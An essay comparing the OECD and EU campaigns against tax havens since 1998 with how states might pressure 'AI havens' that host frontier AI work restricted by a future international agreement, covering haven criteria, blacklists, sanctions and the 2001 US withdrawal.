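# The OECD and EU Campaigns Against Tax Havens as a Model for Pressure on AI Havens

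## What a tax haven offers and what an AI haven would offer

A tax haven is a jurisdiction that helps residents of other countries escape tax at home through low or no taxes, secrecy or both. Since 1998 a group of mostly rich countries has campaigned to make such places change their laws. Most of the targets were small jurisdictions whose economies depend heavily on selling financial services to foreigners. The campaigners published lists of offenders, reviewed one another's laws, prosecuted banks, wrote reporting rules and threatened to close their markets. They got much of what they wanted on bank secrecy but a good deal less on corporate tax.

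If states agree to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems, a country that stays outside the agreement could become an AI haven by hosting the work that the others restrict. Whether the campaigns against tax havens offer a model for dealing with such a country depends partly on what the tax havens sold and to whom.

### Why a tax office needs foreign bank records

Kudrle and Eden's *The Campaign Against Tax Havens* (2003) traces the international tax system back to a presumption of residence taxation, under which the main right to tax income belongs to the country where its owner resides. When they wrote, the United States applied this principle most consistently, taxing its citizens and firms on their worldwide income, though it let firms defer some of the tax until they brought the profit home. By convention, the country where someone works or a subsidiary operates taxes the income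 first, and the United States gives credit for that tax. On an income of 100, with a tax of 15 abroad and 35 at home, the taxpayer would owe the home country the remaining 20.

Income from ordinary savings mostly escapes tax in the country where it is earned. Countries used to levy withholding taxes on it, which the payer deducts before the money leaves. But lenders could so easily take their capital elsewhere that borrowers ended up bearing the tax, and most OECD members dropped it. That leaves only the saver's home country to tax the interest.

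To tax the income its residents earn abroad, a home country has to know about it. Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) gives the example of a French household. If the household keeps its money in a French bank, the bank automatically reports the income to the tax authorities, so evading personal income tax on it is impossible. Before the reforms, a Swiss bank sent no such report, and the French authorities had to rely on what the household declared. Tax specialists call the first arrangement third-party reporting because the information comes from someone other than the taxpayer.

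Kudrle and Eden cite a US General Accounting Office estimate that Americans complied with the tax law on 90 percent of domestic income and 30 percent of foreign income, and a guess that Germany taxed perhaps 20 percent of its residents' foreign income. Figures on illegal behaviour are always rough, and these are more than twenty years old, but an error of ten or twenty points would not close the gap between the two American rates.

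Bank secrecy laws kept banks from reporting clients' accounts to foreign tax offices. Switzerland already had a reputation for discretion when, in 1934, it made breaking bank secrecy a crime and extended the protection to foreigners' accounts. From then on, a bank employee who told a foreign tax office about a client was breaking Swiss law. Other European jurisdictions copied the rule over the following decades, and some tried to strengthen it. The French tax office, for example, had no powers in Zurich, so it could get the records only if Switzerland changed its law or France could put pressure on the bank itself. Both possibilities recur throughout the history of the campaigns.

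Shell companies added a second layer. A shell company does no business of its own and exists to hold something for someone else. Johannesen and Zucman describe tax evaders who set up sham corporations with addresses in Panama or the British Virgin Islands and put their Swiss accounts in the companies' names. A French evader's account could then belong on paper to a Panamanian customer, so statistics on French-owned deposits did not include it. Chains of ownership can be much longer. In *Offshore*, an essay for the security-law site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a trust in Liechtenstein that owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami, all for one Russian oligarch.

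Bank secrecy has declined now that tax authorities automatically send each other account data every year, but shell companies can still hide who owns an asset. CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* summarises a study by the research institute DIW Berlin, which found that the true owners of assets behind corporate structures are still hard to identify.

Governments cared about tax havens because of the sums involved. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) puts offshore financial wealth at the equivalent of 7 percent of world GDP and estimates that taxpayers failed to report more than 90 percent of it before the reforms.

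### Hidden accounts and booked profits

Tax havens serve firms as well as individuals with secret accounts. Kudrle and Eden point out that a haven can reduce foreigners' taxes by hosting real activity, letting them assign activity to it on paper, or hiding what they own. In their example, a firm that moves its operations from Cincinnati to Ireland for the lower tax rate changes economic activity in both places. When a Cincinnati citizen invests through a Caribbean haven, however, the money may go straight back to American borrowers, so that the only real change is lower US tax revenue.

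The citizen is committing evasion, which means breaking the law by concealing income. Multinational companies mostly practise avoidance, which means arranging their affairs so that they legally owe less tax. A company might let a subsidiary in a low-tax jurisdiction own a trademark and charge the rest of the group for using it, so that the profit appears in the subsidiary's accounts. No one needs to hide this profit, and even a tax office with perfect information about it cannot tax it under the existing rules.

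The campaigns therefore used different tools against hidden accounts and profit booking. They demanded information about the accounts, first on request and later automatically. To curb profit booking, they tried to rewrite the tax rules through an OECD project on "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS) and a 15 percent minimum tax on multinationals, which countries agreed to in outline in 2021.

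The results differ just as much, and only the campaign against hidden accounts counts as a success. EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion by individuals has fallen by a factor of about three in ten years, and credits the automatic exchange of bank data. According to Tax Journal's *New report proposes billionaire tax*, the same report counts $1 trillion of corporate profits booked in tax havens in 2022, with little sign of progress after several years of the BEPS project, and finds that governments have weakened the minimum tax since 2021. The minimum tax is still being developed. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) describes a September 2026 package that sets out how countries will review one another's minimum tax laws.

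### The campaigns from 1998 to 2026

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, wrote most of the standards. The G20, a forum of the largest economies, backed them with a political threat in 2009. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes (the Global Forum) reviews how its members apply the exchange standards. The Council of the EU, here made up of the member states' finance ministers, decides which jurisdictions go on the EU's own list.

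The OECD's framework against harmful tax competition dates to 1998 (OECD 2000). The 1998 report concentrated on activities that move easily across borders, such as financial services, rather than on low taxes as such, and the OECD denied that it wanted to dictate any country's tax rate. The EU's list came much later, and International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* criticized the first edition for leaving out known tax havens. Eunews' *Panama and Vietnam removed from the EU's blacklist of tax havens* (2026) covers the latest edition.

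| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The OECD publishes *Harmful Tax Competition* |
| 2000 | A follow-up report names jurisdictions that the OECD considers tax havens |
| 2001 | The US Treasury withdraws its support for much of the project |
| 2008–2009 | US authorities pursue the Swiss bank UBS over its American clients' hidden accounts |
| April 2009 | The G20 threatens sanctions and the OECD lists 42 havens with too few exchange treaties; Johannesen and Zucman note that all of them promised to comply within five days |
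| 2010 | The Global Forum starts its peer reviews; the United States passes FATCA, a law that makes foreign banks report their American customers |
| 2014 | Countries agree on the Common Reporting Standard for automatic exchange, and start to apply it from 2016 |
| December 2017 | The Council of the EU adopts its first list: 17 jurisdictions on the blacklist and 47 on the grey list, by International Tax Review's count |
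| 2021 | Countries agree in outline on the 15 percent minimum tax |
| February 2026 | The EU blacklist stands at ten names after Vietnam joins it |
| 9 October 2026 | Panama and Vietnam move to the grey list; Eunews counts eight names left, all of them small territories except Russia |

### What an AI haven would be

An AI haven is a jurisdiction where AI work restricted by an international agreement can continue because the local government does not apply the restrictions. A developer could train a larger model there than the agreement allows, or skip tests that the agreement requires. A compute haven is an AI haven that matters because it hosts large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large models.

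A saver's money never has to be physically in the Caribbean, but a compute haven has to host chips and supply them with power. It is therefore more like Ireland in the Cincinnati example than like a bank in the Cayman Islands. An AI haven could also conceivably have no chips and simply register the company that owns a model, while the machines ran elsewhere.

The customer's location also matters. Automatic exchange worked against the French household because the household still lived in France, where the tax office could act on the information. An AI developer that rents machines in a haven but keeps its staff and owners in a member state would be exposed in the same way. If the developer moved everything to the haven, information about it would be of little use to member states unless they could persuade the haven's government to act.

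All of this is a forecast, because no binding international limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) appears to be in force, so no country can yet be a haven from one. Tshilidzi Marwala's essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026) describes what the UN, the G20 and similar bodies have produced as guiding principles that mostly lack legal force. *AI regulation*, a 2025 law article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, observes that nothing like the safeguards on nuclear weapons exists for AI. The nearest thing to a binding cross-border rule is the EU's AI Act, which covers providers outside the EU if their systems affect the EU market, but it is the law of one bloc.

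Today's data centres are also mainly in places that don't resemble the tax havens. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, a paper of April 2026, finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific together host over 90 percent of the AI computing capacity that leading firms are projected to have. It treats the Middle East as an emerging location, with fiscal incentives and governments that want to diversify their economies. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* describes a Saudi proposal to give designated data centres sovereign status, modelled on diplomatic missions. If the analogy with embassies holds, the guest state's law would apply to its data centres in Saudi Arabia, so a developer would not escape that law by moving there.

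### Who expects AI havens, and why

Nussbaum thinks offshore AI is coming quickly. He starts from the similarities between illicit finance and illicit AI. Both cross borders almost instantly and involve assets that are hard to find or seize, and investigating either requires several countries to cooperate. His example is a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He adds that American states already compete in this way, Delaware for company registrations and South Dakota for trusts, and he expects them to do the same with AI.

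He also draws a comparison with shipping. Panama and Liberia register a disproportionate share of the world's large vessels, which lets the owners avoid stricter safety and labour rules. He reasons that if owners can do this with huge objects that anyone can track, software must be even harder to pin down. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a ship's legal ownership can easily move to Panama even if the ship hardly ever calls there, while a data centre has to stay in the country whose grid it uses. In his own example, the hardware is in Brazil, which is not a small financial centre.

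Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose. His forecast depends on models becoming small and cheap enough for less scrupulous organisations to run. That may well happen with models at any given level of capability, but an agreement on frontier AI would target the largest systems of its day, which need the most chips.

Lancieri and colleagues raise a similar worry with a simple game. A government regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade, which they define as moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still hoping to serve customers in the first one. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. When several governments play, companies can share their gains with a host that keeps its rules light. The host gains jobs and exports, while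 other countries bear the harm. Their example is Ireland, which drew technology firms with low taxes and light regulation. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

How hard it is to evade regulation depends on the product, according to the article. Evasion is hard for firms that rely on large, indivisible physical assets, because a state can seize them, and easy for digital services. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and showed the snippets in Europe without incurring liability there. AI shares features of both, since training needs a great deal of hardware but the finished model is a file. The article predicts that the shortage of chips will ease and data will become the scarcer input. If so, a haven might attract AI developers through loose copyright and privacy law at least as much as through computing capacity.

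Lancieri and colleagues call evasion of new rules relatively rare, partly because firms know that governments can extend those rules to reach them abroad. When an American court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data held by US companies wherever it is stored. Apple and Meta responded to EU regulation by withholding some AI models from Europe, which is withdrawal rather than evasion.

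Others also expect developers to relocate, but they don't add much evidence. Marwala's essay warns that developers may move when they find safety audits too burdensome. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on regulating AI through the companies that rent out computing power, cites the risk of customers relocating as a reason for international coordination. None of these works documents a frontier developer that has moved its training to escape a safety rule. They argue from finance, shipping and the internet, so the case for expecting AI havens depends on how well those comparisons hold.

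An AI haven could be a large country. In a summary for the magazine ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, as a possible invitation to firms to move to the United States. The United States would not respond to being blacklisted the way a small country like Vanuatu does.

Small jurisdictions are more exposed to outside pressure. Kudrle and Eden explain that a haven needs a reputation for law and order and good connections to the rest of the world, and that other states could ultimately attack its financial links or even its air service. Such threats make it less attractive to remain a haven. A compute haven would also need some things from abroad, starting with chips. The question is which kinds of pressure changed the behaviour of small financial centres, and whether they would work on a compute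 haven.

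## How the OECD defined a tax haven in 1998

Governments have to agree on which places count as havens before they can put pressure on them, and the members of an AI agreement would have to do the same. In May 1996, ministers of OECD member countries asked for measures against tax competition that distorted investment, which led to the OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998). In a 1987 study, the OECD had relied on reputation. A good sign of a tax haven was that it offered itself as one or was generally recognised as one. The 1998 report kept a small part of that test and set out four factors for identifying tax havens.

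### The four factors

The first factor is that a jurisdiction imposes no or only nominal tax on the income in question. The tax code shows whether it does, but the rate alone is not enough to tell, because a jurisdiction can define its domestic income so narrowly that it taxes almost nothing. The OECD never set a percentage below which a tax is nominal.

The second is a lack of effective exchange of information. Reviewers had to look for laws or administrative practices that stopped a tax authority from obtaining information or passing it on, such as bank secrecy or permission to open anonymous accounts. Some havens had signed treaties to help foreign authorities investigate drug trafficking or criminal tax fraud. The OECD did not consider this enough, because foreign tax offices still lacked the bank records they needed to detect ordinary avoidance.

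The third factor, a lack of transparency, concerns how a jurisdiction applies its own rules. Under the 1998 report, taxpayers must be able to read the terms of a tax rule and hold the authorities to them, and foreign tax offices must be able to find out how the rule was applied to a particular taxpayer. A secretly negotiated tax rate fails this test, and a deliberately lax audit policy can also count against a country. The OECD's follow-up report, *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), adds poor financial disclosure and weak regulatory supervision.

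The fourth factor is that the law does not require substantial activity. If a company can book profits in a jurisdiction without adding value there, the jurisdiction is probably trying to attract business that exists only for tax reasons. The OECD admitted that substantial activity was difficult to judge because managing money can be real work, although a company that exists only on paper is easy to recognise.

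To count as a tax haven, a jurisdiction had to impose no or only nominal tax. Such a jurisdiction "may" qualify on that basis alone if it also offered itself to non-residents as a place to escape tax at home, or was seen as one. It would "typically" qualify if it seriously limited other countries' access to information. The remaining factors could confirm the finding, with a weight that depended on the context. The 2000 review also considered the size of the untaxed offshore sector relative to the rest of the economy.

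These criteria would not transfer well to a compute haven. A data centre full of AI chips is a substantial activity, so the fourth factor would never apply. The 1998 report also left out tax incentives for plant, buildings and equipment, which a country would normally use to attract a data centre. An AI agreement would have to rely mainly on its own version of the first factor, the absence of the agreed restrictions, and on whether outsiders could find out what was running on the machines.

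### A different test for countries with an income tax

The OECD used "haven" only for places that could fund their public services with little or no income tax. Such a place has no reason to help other countries protect their income tax, so the OECD did not expect much cooperation from it. A country that relies on income tax but offers a low-tax deal for some activities could lose revenue itself, so the OECD thought it more likely to agree to joint action. It called such a deal a preferential regime and assessed the regime rather than the country.

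| | Tax haven | Harmful preferential regime |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No or only nominal tax | Low or zero effective tax on the relevant income |
| Other key factors | Poor exchange of information, lack of transparency, no substantial activity required | Poor exchange of information, lack of transparency, ring-fencing |
| First assessment | By a forum of OECD members | By the country itself, then by other members |
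| Consequence | Listing, and possibly coordinated sanctions | Members were to remove the harmful features by April 2003 |

Ring-fencing means that a country shields its own economy from its low-tax regime. *The OECD Tax Competition Initiative* (Salinas, 2003), a law article critical of the project, gives the example of a country that taxes its residents at 40 percent and offers foreign investors a much lower rate. The country keeps its own tax base while drawing investment away from others. A country can get the same result by barring companies in the regime from the domestic market. The OECD regarded ring-fencing as strong evidence of harm because it reasoned that a government would not protect its own economy from a harmless regime. The idea could be useful for AI, since a country that forbade its own firms to train certain models but let foreigners train them in a special zone would be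 ring-fencing in much the same sense.

Eight lesser factors could count against a regime, including a negotiable tax rate and promotion of the regime as a way to save tax. Reviewers were then supposed to ask whether the regime created new activity or only moved it from elsewhere, whether the activity was in proportion to the income, and whether tax was the main reason for locating the activity there. The OECD compared governments to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because all would be better off without such incentives but each feels compelled to offer them.

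The OECD's *Recommendation on Counteracting Harmful Tax Competition* (1998) let taxpayers who were benefiting from a member's existing regime at the end of 2000 keep those benefits until the end of 2005. The guidelines were not binding. In 2000 the OECD listed 47 potentially harmful regimes in 21 of its 29 member countries, but had not yet decided whether any of them was actually harmful.

### Two hard cases

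Under the 1998 wording, an island with no income tax could well be a tax haven even if it answers every foreign request for information. It would meet the first factor, no or nominal tax, but not the second, a lack of information exchange. Whether it counted as a haven would then depend on how outsiders see it and whether companies can book profits there without any real activity. A foreign tax office that gets full information can already tax its own residents on their island accounts, so the remaining complaint would be about the profits companies book there. The Cayman Islands are an example of the tax part of this case. Salinas notes that the islands had never levied an income tax and cites their financial secretary's view that the system was not designed to attract business, but they still met the OECD's criteria.

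An OECD member with high income taxes and strict bank secrecy could not be a tax haven under the 1998 definition, however much foreign money its banks hid, because it raised significant revenue from income tax. Reviewers could only examine its special regimes one at a time, and only those with a low effective tax rate. The OECD called a lack of access to information potentially one of the most harmful features of a regime, and recommended that countries review their bank secrecy laws. But it left the taxation of interest on foreign savings, particularly bank deposits, for separate work.

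The 2000 list of members' regimes shows the effect. It includes Switzerland's administrative and service companies and Luxembourg's regimes for reinsurance, finance branches and fund management, but not either country's bank secrecy. A depositor could hide income in much the same way in Switzerland or the Bahamas, but only the Bahamas could be a tax haven under the OECD's definition.

### From 47 jurisdictions to a list of seven

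The OECD set up a Forum on Harmful Tax Practices to apply the criteria. The Forum used published sources to pick 47 jurisdictions that might meet the criteria. It asked each one for information, met with them and drafted factual reports, many of which the jurisdictions accepted as accurate. It made its evaluations in November 1999, and the OECD Council endorsed them on 16 June 2000.

Six jurisdictions stayed off the list by promising beforehand, at the highest political level, to end their harmful tax practices. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Implementing the Proposals* (2000) names them as Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino. The published list had 35 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Jersey, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Panama. The other six of the original 47 presumably did not meet the criteria.

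The June list was a warning. The Council asked members not to base new sanctions on it and gave the 35 listed jurisdictions until 31 July 2001 to make a commitment. Any that did not would automatically go on a separate list of uncooperative tax havens, which members could use as a basis for sanctions.

A jurisdiction made its commitment in a letter to the OECD's Secretary-General, signed by an official with authority over tax and regulation. It promised to end its harmful practices by 31 December 2005 and to introduce no new ones in the meantime. It then had six months to agree on a plan with the Forum that included one significant step in the first year. The OECD would keep it off the second list for a year at a time, as long as it made a new public commitment to each stage of the plan.

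The OECD later moved the deadline to February 2002. According to Salinas, it also stopped using the substantial activities test to decide who was uncooperative, so a commitment to transparency and exchange of information was enough. Several governments attached conditions to their letters. In April 2002 the OECD published the second list, with seven names: Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu. Nauru and Vanuatu came off it in 2003, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands in 2007. Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco came off in May 2009, a month after the G20 threatened sanctions.

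### The threatened measures

The OECD proposed eleven defensive measures, meaning domestic rules that make dealings with a listed jurisdiction costlier. Members could:

- refuse deductions, exemptions or credits for transactions with a listed haven, refuse relief for tax paid there, and refuse to let firms deduct the cost of setting up companies there;
- charge withholding taxes on payments to its residents, or a levy on certain transactions;
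- make taxpayers report their dealings with it, with heavy penalties, allow no excuses that would normally reduce a penalty, and audit those dealings more closely;
- tax residents immediately on the income of foreign companies they control, extend all their existing defensive rules to the listed havens, and end or refuse tax treaties with them.

The OECD also invited governments to consider the list when they decided on non-essential aid.

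Several of these rules were already in use. Fourteen OECD members had rules on controlled foreign companies by 1996, Spain refused deductions for services from tax havens unless the taxpayer could prove that the transaction was real, and some countries had ended treaties with havens. The OECD wanted members to act together because a country acting alone mostly drives the activity somewhere else. The Clinton administration proposed reducing the foreign tax credit for income from certain havens, but the proposal was never adopted. Members do not appear ever to have applied the measures as a coordinated package, so the jurisdictions that made commitments by 2002 must have been responding to the prospect of joint sanctions or the embarrassment of being listed.

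### The objections

Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained when the OECD Council approved the 1998 report. Switzerland had seriously considered a veto. Both governments said the report did not bind them and complained that it covered finance and other services but ignored industry. They also argued that a country could levy a withholding tax on interest instead of handing over information. Switzerland added that treating low tax rates as a sign of harm protected high-tax countries.

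The OECD answered some of these objections in the report itself. It had left out industry only "at this stage", and it was studying withholding taxes separately. The report also did not cover countries whose general tax rate was merely lower than their neighbours'. That last answer seems fair, because a low rate alone never made a regime harmful. Luxembourg had a stronger objection, that reputation had no objective basis, since a zero-tax country could be classed as a haven just because unnamed outsiders perceived it as one. Luxembourg also suspected that the real purpose was to abolish bank secrecy, which was a reasonable reading of where the project was heading, given which criteria remained after 2001.

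Switzerland also predicted that a selective and repressive approach would give places whose economies depend on low taxes no reason to cooperate. Most of them made commitments, so the prediction was too pessimistic, at least about what they would sign.

Salinas objects that the OECD did not effectively consult the havens while drafting the 1998 report. The OECD pointed to three regional seminars with non-member countries, but none of the participants it named was among the 41 jurisdictions that later made an early commitment or appeared on the June 2000 list. His claim that the OECD afterwards only told the havens how to comply is less convincing, because the Forum did gather their evidence and check its facts with them.

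He also calls the commitments coerced, because the havens depended on OECD members for trade. The OECD described its process as cooperative and open, which is hard to reconcile with its deadline and list of sanctions. Some havens feared losing up to a quarter of their GDP. The OECD accepted that their economies might suffer and offered to look for ways to help them restructure, but it did not commit a sum of money.

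Salinas is partly right that the OECD's criteria were vague. The OECD set no threshold for nominal tax and no weights for the factors, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same jurisdiction. But his example is weak. He points out that the United States cut its top corporate rate to 34 percent in 1986 and never became a target. That rate was low for an industrial country, but it was well above nominal.

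His stronger evidence of a double standard concerns interest. In 1984 the United States abolished its 30 percent withholding tax on the interest that foreigners earned on portfolio investments, and by one estimate this drew $300 billion out of Latin America. Foreigners also paid no withholding tax on interest from American bank deposits, and the United States had full exchange of information only with Canada. It could not be a tax haven under the 1998 definition because it raised so much from income tax. But an exemption that only foreigners could use, and about which their home countries received little information, looks very much like a ring-fenced preferential regime. The only American regime on the 2000 list was the one for foreign sales corporations.

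## The United States withdraws its support in 2001

The United States had been one of the OECD campaign's strongest supporters. It co-chaired the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices from October 1998 to October 2000. The OECD named 35 tax havens in June 2000. In the US Treasury's *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*, Secretary Lawrence Summers called this a crucial step. Less than a year later his successor, Paul O'Neill, announced that he objected to much of the project. The listed jurisdictions then had less than twelve weeks left to make their commitments.

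### What the OECD needed from the United States

The OECD can publish a list of tax havens but cannot tax anyone, so member governments would have to enact all the defensive measures it had proposed. A haven could probably tolerate a withholding tax in Belgium, but not so easily one in the United States.

Senator Carl Levin explained why at a July 2001 hearing, recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001). Offshore banks usually keep their clients' money in correspondent accounts, which are accounts at larger banks in New York or another financial centre, so that they can move and invest it there. Offshore brokers also need access to foreign capital markets.

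Levin thought the threat of joint sanctions was already working. To stay off the 2000 list, the Cayman Islands had accepted terms for exchanging tax information that they had rejected for years. He also pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, which published its own list with a threat of sanctions in the same month as the OECD. Within a year, four countries had improved their laws enough to be removed from the Task Force's list.

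The tax threat was weaker than it looked, however. Many of the OECD's measures would have required new American laws, and Congress had not adopted those the Clinton administration proposed in its last budget. The havens therefore had some reason to doubt the sanctions even before the administration changed.

### The lobbying and O'Neill's statement

The governments on the list began to coordinate soon after it was published. Sullivan traces their campaign in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (2007), which draws on the political scientist J.C. Sharman's book *Havens in a Storm*. Caribbean leaders discussed a common defence at a summit in July 2000, and Commonwealth finance ministers took it up in September. The listed governments challenged the OECD in public, lobbied the more sympathetic member states and formed their own organisation in March 2001. They presented themselves as small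 countries with few other ways to earn a living, bullied by a club they could not join.

The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a new group that defended tax competition, organised the opposition in Washington. Its president, Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican congressional staffer, worked closely with Daniel Mitchell, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their supporters flooded the Treasury with letters, many from anti-tax Republicans. The Congressional Black Caucus also wrote, out of concern for Caribbean economies. Donna Christensen, whose House district, the US Virgin Islands, was on the OECD's list, made the same point in *Christensen Asks O'Neill to Reject 'Harmful' OECD Tax Initiative* (2001).

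After a meeting of G7 finance ministers in February 2001, O'Neill said that parts of the project were under review but that he supported its emphasis on transparency and information exchange. On 10 May, however, he said he had serious concerns. Accountancy Age's *OECD pledges to continue with crackdown* quotes his complaint about the premise that "low tax rates are somehow suspect". He also objected to any group of countries interfering in how another country designs its tax system.

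He gave fuller reasons in July, in the *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*. He thought that tax competition forces governments to become more efficient, as competition does with businesses. He found the substantial activities test unclear, and he considered it unfair that havens faced sanctions from July 2001 while OECD members with similar failings faced none until at least April 2003. He thought these problems distracted from getting the information about its own tax evaders that the United States badly needed.

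O'Neill's complaint about tax rates was his weakest. Levin replied that the OECD had accepted the Cayman Islands' commitment even though the islands still had no income tax. The complaint about timing was much stronger, and O'Neill reported that every G7 country agreed with it.

### The project before and after

American officials stayed in the negotiations and got most of what they asked for, although newspapers reported that the United States had pulled out. The OECD set out the new terms in its November 2001 progress report.

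| | June 2000 | November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What a haven had to address to avoid the list of uncooperative havens | Transparency, information exchange and regimes without substantial activity | Transparency and information exchange |
| Deadline for the commitment | 31 July 2001 | 28 February 2002 |
| Time to agree on a plan afterwards | 6 months | 12 months |
| Earliest coordinated defensive measures | After 31 July 2001 | No earlier than against OECD members with harmful regimes |
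| End of the harmful practices | 31 December 2005 | 31 December 2005 |

The four criteria of 1998 still defined a tax haven, but only two now determined whether a haven was uncooperative and could face joint sanctions. Jurisdictions that had already promised to address the substantial activities test could reconsider that part of their promise.

Because that test was hard to apply, reviewers had looked for ring-fencing instead. O'Neill pointed out that this could only identify places with an income tax. A place without one has no tax break to ring-fence, so the purest tax havens would have passed.

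The OECD did not relax its rules for members' preferential regimes, and it still counted ring-fencing against them. Owen (2004) reports in *Offshore Survey* that by 2004 members had abolished or were abolishing 18 of the 47 regimes identified in 2000 and had amended another 14. The OECD had cleared 13, and two, in Switzerland and Luxembourg, were still under discussion. On paper, OECD members had to change more than the havens did.

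Belgium and Portugal abstained from the 2001 report. Luxembourg, which had opposed the project from the start, now complained that the OECD had moved further away from combating harmful competition over where businesses locate.

### What the United States still wanted

O'Neill wanted to be able to ask a foreign government about a particular taxpayer and get an answer. His example was a bank in the Cayman Islands run by John Mathewson. The bank had more than 1,000 depositors, over 95 percent of them American, and held over $150 million when it closed in 1995. US authorities convicted more than 20 of its clients of tax evasion, but only because Mathewson gave them his records. The United States had information agreements with just five of the 35 listed havens.

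At the hearing, Levin compared the number of Americans who reported accounts in each haven with what he knew about its financial industry. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 87 such taxpayers for Antigua, but the owner of a single Antiguan bank estimated that it had about 4,000 American clients. O'Neill would not draw conclusions from the figures, but he promised that within a year he would have agreements covering more than half of all offshore companies.

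O'Neill was less clear about sanctions. In his written statement he said that lists and defensive measures would not ultimately help countries enforce their tax laws, and that the threat of them was highly coercive. Levin answered that they were meant to be coercive. When pressed, O'Neill said he would support sanctions if persuasion failed, as well as legislation to allow them. A haven could reasonably conclude from these answers that it had time before any sanctions.

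The Treasury soon signed agreements with the Cayman Islands, in November 2001, and with the Bahamas and the British Virgin Islands, in early 2002. *Treasury Secretary O'Neill's Signing Ceremony Statement* records another with the Kingdom of the Netherlands, covering the Netherlands Antilles. These were important financial centres, and the British Virgin Islands alone had registered about 360,000 offshore companies.

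But the agreements provided for information exchange only on request. Under the agreement with the Bahamas, the IRS had to apply in writing, name the person, describe the information and the period, say where the information was likely to be, and explain why it was relevant. Sullivan objects that such requests can help confirm a suspicion but not find evaders. He cites IRS figures showing that taxpayers complied on 96 percent of income when third parties reported it fully, but on only 46 percent when there was little or no such reporting.

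### Did the retreat ruin the campaign?

Sharman thinks the small states had largely won by 2002. The OECD had given up its ambition to regulate tax competition, and the July 2001 deadline passed without sanctions. The OECD later admitted it did not intend to use them. Many havens also made their promises conditional on what their competitors did, so he thinks they had in effect promised nothing. Sullivan adds that by 2007 about 15 information agreements existed between OECD members and the 33 committed havens, out of a possible 990. Deposits in the Cayman Islands had tripled since the project began.

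The tax scholar Alex Easson, whom Sullivan quotes, thought that the United States had taken over the project for its own purposes, which were to get information about money laundering, terrorism and individual tax evasion. The project's original aim had been to eliminate tax regimes that gave privileges to mobile businesses.

Sullivan is not sure that O'Neill did much damage. He thinks the original project lacked focus and that its language about "tax competition" gave its opponents an easy target, whereas bank secrecy would have been much harder for them to defend. He regards the delay and the loss of the substantial activities test as unimportant, and blames the havens' conditional promises for most of the slow progress.

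The lobbyists provide some evidence for his view. The Heritage Foundation's *The OECD Pulls A Bait-and-Switch On the U.S. Treasury* complains that the Treasury was close to accepting information exchange. The foundation feared that foreign governments would use the information to tax income earned in America, and that the United States would lose investment as a result. O'Neill had rejected the part of the project that the lobby criticized most loudly and kept the part that threatened bank secrecy.

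The effects on the campaign's demand and on its threat seem best judged separately. The narrower demand survived, and the G20 could take it up in 2009 without starting an argument about tax rates. But the narrowing weakened the campaign against companies that book profits in havens, because information alone does not make those profits taxable. The threat almost disappeared between 2001 and 2008, and few havens did much during that time. Progress resumed when American prosecutors went after the Swiss bank UBS and the G20 threatened sanctions. O'Neill probably delayed the campaign against hidden accounts by several years, but its goal survived.

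### The break with the minimum tax in 2025

The 15 percent minimum tax on multinationals relies on other countries to collect what a low-tax country does not. If a group pays 5 percent on its profits in some country, the parent company's home country can charge roughly the missing 10 points under the "income inclusion rule". If it does not, other countries where the group operates can collect them under the "undertaxed profits rule". The low-tax country can pre-empt both rules by charging a domestic top-up tax.

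In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. By May, the accounting firm Eide Bailly reported, the Treasury was demanding that American companies never be subject to the tax. Congress was considering Section 899, known as the "revenge tax", which would have raised taxes on residents of offending countries. In June the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parents, on the stated ground that existing US law taxed their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

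Congress left Section 899 out of the final act, but the threat remained. Mondaq's *Treasury Considers Reviving Revenge Tax if OECD Deal Falls Through* reports that Treasury official Kenneth Kies told lawmakers at a September meeting that the department would support reviving Section 899 if the OECD deal fell through.

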